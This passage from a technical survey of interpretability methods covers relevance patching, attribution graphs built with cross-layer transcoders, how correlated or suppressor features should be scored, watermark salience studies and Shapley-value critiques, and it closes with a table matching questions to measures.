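*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. For example, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread. An ordinary gradient includes the effect of a change on this divisor, while RelP treats the divisor as a constant. Activation functions such as GELU multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input, and RelP holds that factor constant too. This replaces the curve with a straight line through the origin, as DeepLIFT does with a reference of zero.

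Relevance patching needs the same number of passes as attribution patching. Jafari and colleagues compared both with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about names like those above. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
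| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

Across eight models and three kinds of component, attribution patching was better than relevance patching only for the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. Relevance patching was often much better, but its accuracy was much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A high correlation with the true effects doesn't mean that the estimated effect sizes are right, since estimates that were all half the true effect would have a correlation of 1.

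Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching only with the basic method and didn't score queries or keys, so these results don't show that relevance patching can replace AtP\*. The usual relevance rule for attention, which they left out, treats the attention weights as constants. It would give queries and keys no credit, because they affect the output only through those weights.

Jafari and colleagues also searched for circuits that match verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70M, using features from sparse autoencoders. The circuits they found with relevance patching were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. They measured faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with its mean, so spoofing could also affect these scores.

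### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic method for building a partly linear substitute for a language model. The method trains a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the model's MLPs using learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

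To explain a prompt, they run the original model and record its attention weights and normalisation divisors. They then freeze these numbers, replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features, and add an error term for any part of an MLP's output that the features don't reproduce. The only remaining non-linearity is each feature's threshold, below which its activation is zero.

The attribution graph connects the prompt's tokens, features and error terms to later features and to the output. The connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

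$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all linear paths between them. The connections into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had earlier used similar inserted modules to make these parts of the computation linear.

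Contributions that sum exactly to a feature's activation don't give the effect of removing a source. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and gets 0.8 from one source and 0.4 from another, so its activation is 1.2. Removing the smaller source leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0, a drop of 1.2 instead of 0.4.

The substitute's output also matches the model's exactly on the chosen prompt, only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Without the error terms and the frozen values, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which Ameisen and colleagues selected from those the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. In this test, errors in early layers also give later features off-distribution inputs, so those features have to extrapolate.

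Perturbation experiments test whether the graph describes the original model's mechanism. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their perturbation experiments kept attention weights fixed, so they couldn't reveal effects that pass through changes in attention. Grant and colleagues add that some patching experiments multiply a feature's activation by up to 15, which may push the model far from its natural activations.

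A transcoder can also reproduce the original model's outputs through different steps. On a prompt about capital cities, a version with separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model uses the longer chain, the graph is wrong about the mechanism.

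*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores measure how much of the influence in the attribution graph comes from features and tokens rather than from error terms. Both use only the graph, so a high score doesn't show that the original model would respond to an intervention as the graph predicts.

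*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that image models' performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers for all image patches.

Freezing attention leaves out why a head copied information from one token rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The original graph connects the letter B in the prompt to the answer, but doesn't show why the model chose that letter. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

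Their extension splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. These contributions, plus bias and error terms, add up exactly to the score before the softmax. In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to features for a correct answer. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features at option B and added them at another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

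In a different example, changing the model's prediction required altering about 3% to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention weights of the other heads reduced that number by more than half, probably because those heads could no longer compensate for the altered ones.

The extension doesn't fully explain the attention weights, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. To identify which heads carry each connection, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Connections that pass through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so these attributions may apply only to the prompt being explained.

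## What counts as the correct importance of a dependent feature

Calling a feature's score misleading requires some standard for the correct score. For a linear formula with independent features, the usual standards all give the same ranking. When features are dependent, the standards differ, so a score can be correct by one and wrong by another.

### Three standards for one test case

In the ten-feature test case, where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, Hooker and Mentch rank the features by their coefficients. By that standard, $x_1$ should tie with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ at any correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues use the same formula but treat conditional importance as the true value. For $x_1$, this value falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 as $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.9.

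A third possible standard is how well each feature predicts the outcome by itself. The table compares all three standards at $\rho = 0.9$. The scores are on the scale of permutation importance, which is twice the variance a feature accounts for.

| Standard | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_3$ to $x_5$ | $x_7$ | $x_{10}$ | Places of $x_1$ and $x_2$, from the least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.375 | Tied for 4 to 8 |
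| What the other features cannot replace | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.375 | 2 and 3 |
| What the feature predicts alone | 0.60 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.375 | 9 and 10 |

Borgonovo and colleagues report values about 5% higher for the uncorrelated features at $\rho = 0.9$. Their definition gives no reason for a change, so the table uses the theoretical values.

Random forests ranked $x_1$ above $x_3$, which is wrong by the first two standards and right by the third. Permutation importance isn't meant to measure what a feature predicts alone, so agreeing with the third standard doesn't vindicate it. The linear regression gave $x_1$ and $x_3$ the same score, which is right by the coefficients but five times too high by the conditional standard. Borgonovo and colleagues count this as a departure from the truth. But their regression had learned the formula almost perfectly and predicted correctly even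 for impossible rows, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of standard, not from extrapolation.

Each standard suits a different decision. The coefficient matters to someone who can change $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays the same. The conditional importance matters to someone who already measures $x_2$ and is deciding whether to measure $x_1$ too. For someone who can measure only one feature, the relevant standard is how well each feature predicts alone.

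### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino tested four popular methods against the coefficient standard. They review models at the Bank of England and published the results on its staff blog as their own views.

They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, and made the target a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median size of about 0.20. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset, then applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the ranking by true coefficients, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

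They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. It was close to 1 with independent features, but with correlated features the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. For comparison, moving one of ten features from first place to last, and each of the others up one, lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.45. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest coefficients fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

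Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation makes it hard to identify the features that drive a model's behaviour. But they compared the scores with the coefficients that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. A forest may split on a feature that isn't in the formula that generated the data but is correlated with one that is. Crediting this feature describes the forest correctly but counts as an error in the simulation.

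Correlation between features does not affect permutation importance, partial dependence, default LIME or SHAP with marginal replacement when the model is linear. The formula here is linear, so all four methods would have ranked the features equally well in both datasets if they had been applied to the formula itself and the features had the same spread in both. The drop in agreement must therefore come from the fitted models, which either learned something other than the formula or extrapolated badly.

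The linear regression could help separate these causes, because its permutation importance follows its estimated coefficients however correlated the features are. With 50,000 rows, those estimates should be precise. If the noise has the same standard deviation as a feature, and the other features explain 90% of that feature's variance, the standard error of its coefficient is only about 0.014. A poor ranking from the regression would therefore suggest very large noise or features with unequal spreads, neither of which involves extrapolation. The post doesn't report the noise level, the spreads or the version of SHAP.

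The simulation does support the narrower warning that a ranking from one fitted model may not match the ranking of the factors that produced the data. Cickovic and Serafino mention that conditional SHAP relaxes the independence assumption but is hard to scale. By their own standard, it would fail even if estimated perfectly, because in the earlier example of a model that returns $x_1$, it gave 0.45 of the credit to a feature with a coefficient of zero. Their suggestion to score related features as a group, such as all those that describe credit behaviour, is more promising because it avoids dividing credit within the group.

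### Features that only cancel noise

A suppressor variable carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. For example, a microphone in a car records the driver's voice $z$ plus engine noise $d$, so $x_1 = z + d$. A second microphone, next to the engine, records only the noise, so $x_2 = d$. The voice and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the voice exactly.

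At a moment when $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the microphones record 4 and 3, and the model returns 1.

| Features available | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 4 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | −3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal attributions are (4, −3). Someone who knows only that $x_1 = 4$ should expect half of it to be voice, because voice and noise vary equally. Learning $x_2$ first doesn't change the expected voice, but learning it after $x_1$ lowers the expected voice from 2 to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional attributions of (1.5, −0.5). Both methods give $x_2$ a nonzero score, although $x_2$ alone gives no information about $z$.

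*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to 2014 work by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. The argument is that the best possible model must use a suppressor if one is available, so a method that describes the model faithfully will give importance to a feature unrelated to the target. In 2022 Rick Wilming and colleagues proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this standard, $x_2$ must score zero. Otherwise, a medical researcher might look for biological meaning in a measurement that records only scanner noise.

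The obvious reply is that the model does use $x_2$. If the second microphone fails and returns 0, the output jumps from 1 to 4, and an engineer would want an explanation that shows this dependence. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) supports this reply by defining a feature as functionally null only if the prediction function never depends on it, and $x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_2$. The second microphone also matters for accuracy. Without it, the best model predicts half of $x_1$, and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.5.

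Requiring an association with the target also has a drawback. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a target that is the exclusive-or of two independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each feature alone is unrelated to the target, so both would be unimportant under Wilming's condition, even though together they determine the target. Testing features in pairs would make both count as important, but it would do the same for the suppressor $x_2$, which is also uninformative alone but improves the prediction of the voice when $x_1$ is known.

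### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues, who include Haufe and Wilming, also asked whether attributions in practice depend on how informative a feature is. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the balanced version, half the images of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks.

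They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows how often, in percent, a network gave a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat.

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

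The first network did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, so it had clearly learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. The second network did about equally well on all three test sets.

Next they applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each image, they divided the average importance of the watermarked area by that of the whole image. If the scores reflected how informative the watermark was, the confounded network should have had a much higher ratio. Its ratio should also have been high when the watermark was missing, since its absence suggested a cat. If suppression were the main cause, the balanced network should have had a much higher ratio than the network trained without watermarks.

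Neither prediction held. For all three networks, the ratio was high when the test image had a watermark and usually close to 1 when it didn't. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while the watermark's relationship to the class during training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, or how strongly a structure stands out in the image.

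The methods gave the watermark much less importance when bright pixels had low values and dark pixels had high ones. This is expected for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, since pixels close to the baseline tend to get low scores.

High importance for an unfamiliar watermark may be correct about the model. The network trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images and 87.1 on the balanced ones, so the watermark affected its output. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values of the importance scores, so their results don't distinguish evidence for a dog from evidence for a cat. The similar ratios for the confounded and balanced networks are harder to justify, because the test results show that these networks responded to the watermark very differently.

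In a well-known 2019 result, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier of horses and cars. They found high scores on a photographer's watermark and took this as a sign that the classifier relied on it. The classifier may well have done so, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the watermark could have received high scores even if the classifier had ignored it. Testing the classifier on images with the watermark added or removed would give better evidence.

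### Values that guarantee a prediction

Some researchers judge SHAP by a standard from formal logic. They look for the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. They have built small classifiers for which SHAP gives a score of zero to a feature whose value alone guarantees the prediction and nonzero scores to irrelevant features.

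A phone company's billing model shows how this can happen. Customers on a flat rate pay 40 euros a month. Light users who pay by use are billed 10 euros, and heavy users 50. All four combinations of plan and usage are equally common, so the two features are independent and the average bill is 35 euros. We explain the bill of a heavy user on the flat rate.

| Features available | $v$ |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
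| Plan (flat rate) | 40 |
| Usage (heavy) | 45 |
| Both | 40 |

The plan raises the value by 5 if it comes first and lowers it by 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Usage adds 10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. But the flat-rate plan alone guarantees a bill of 40 euros, whatever the customer's usage, so by the logical standard the plan should score higher than usage.

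Neither dependence between features nor extrapolation affects these scores. The Shapley value averages over situations in which the customer's plan is unknown, and in those situations heavy use is evidence of a high bill. The scores correctly divide up the 5-euro difference between this bill and the average bill. They would mislead a customer who took a score of zero to mean that switching plans would not change the bill, because switching would raise it to 50 euros.

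One weakness of the logical standard is that it requires a guarantee over every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. In the lender's model $11x_1 - 10x_2$, both income columns would count as necessary, although either column alone determines the prediction for every real applicant. Another weakness is that the standard only classifies features as relevant or not. If the model's output is continuous, a feature that can change the prediction by a cent counts as just as relevant as one that can change it by a thousand euros, unless the user first decides how large a change matters.

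### What analysts found clear and convincing

People who must act on explanations might judge them by whether they help. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, whose authors mostly work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested this with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets and decided whether each was risky. Each case came with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none, in random order, and the rest of the screen stayed the same.

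The table shows odds ratios for three of the eight kinds. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Replacement for missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, keeping the missing features' links to one another | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, drawing each missing feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
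| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

An odds ratio of 1.58 means that if half of the analysts' ratings would have been above a given confidence level without an explanation, about 61% were above it with one. Conditional values had the largest effect on confidence, but no kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy. According to the audit, explanations may therefore encourage analysts to trust the model too much.

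The results can't rule out useful effects on accuracy. For conditional values, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.4. The effect on confidence is better established, but confidence isn't evidence that an explanation is correct. The audit estimated the Shapley values with a neural network to save time. For conditional values, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation in only 63% of cases on average, compared with at least 80% for the two marginal versions.

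Clarity is an equally poor guide to correctness, since the version rated clearest ignores all dependence between features. Common automatic measures of explanation quality, such as how quickly the model's certainty falls when the top features are removed, didn't predict higher clarity or confidence either.

### Matching the measure to the question

Raskutti and colleagues suggest starting from what makes a feature irrelevant. They define four kinds of irrelevance besides functional irrelevance. A feature is marginally null if it is independent of the outcome, and conditionally null if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. It is risk-null if the best available model predicts equally well without it. It is causally null if changing it in the world would not change the outcome.

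The second microphone is marginally null because its recording alone carries no information about the driver's voice, and causally null because altering the recording wouldn't change the voice. It isn't null in the other three senses. The first microphone is also causally null, even though its recording alone does carry information about the voice.

Some of these kinds coincide under suitable conditions. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, it is marginally null exactly when it is causally null. A conditionally null feature is also risk-null if the available models are flexible enough, but it may not be if they are too restricted. Suppose that $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that both $x_2$ and the outcome equal $x_1^2$. Then $x_2$ is conditionally null because $x_1$ determines it, but a linear regression predicts perfectly with $x_2$ and no better than the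 average without it. The error measure also matters. A feature that affects only how widely the outcome varies, not its mean, carries information about the outcome but has a LOCO score of zero under squared error.

Even when a method suits the question, a score of zero may not mean the feature is irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature also gets a Shapley value of zero if its positive and negative contributions cancel, like those of the phone plan.

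Raskutti and colleagues also compared methods on simulated data whose features formed chains, in which each feature influenced the next and only the last influenced the outcome directly. SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among its features, gave importance to the earlier features, and the researchers say it performed worse than all the other methods. That judgment is correct if the aim is to find features that add information to the rest. But by their own classification, the earlier features are associated with the outcome and affect it causally, so a user interested in association or causation would want those features to score above zero.

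The table matches common questions to the measures that answer them.

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature alone carry information about the outcome? | Mutual information, or correlation if the relationship is a straight line | Misses features that matter only in combination |
| Does it add information that the other features lack? | Conditional permutation or knockoffs | Needs a good model of how the features depend on one another |
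| How much accuracy would a new model lose without it? | LOCO or permute-and-relearn | Near-duplicates all score low unless scored as a group |
| How does the model's average output change with the feature, near real cases? | Accumulated local effects | Opposite effects can cancel |
| What would the model return if someone changed this input? | Running the model on the changed input | The new input may be one that never occurs |
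| How do the program's inputs account for the gap between this prediction and the average? | Marginal Shapley values | Depend on extrapolation when features are dependent |
| What does each feature's value reveal about this prediction? | Conditional Shapley values | Credit features that the model does not use, and are hard to estimate |
| Which values are enough to guarantee this prediction? | The smallest sufficient sets of feature values | Count impossible inputs and ignore the size of effects |
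| Has the model learned a suspected shortcut? | Accuracy on test data where the shortcut no longer works | Someone has to suspect the shortcut first |
| Would changing the feature in the world change the outcome? | A randomised experiment or a causal model | Attribution scores for a predictive model cannot replace either |
| Does an explanation improve people's decisions? | A controlled trial with the people who will use it | Small trials can miss real effects |
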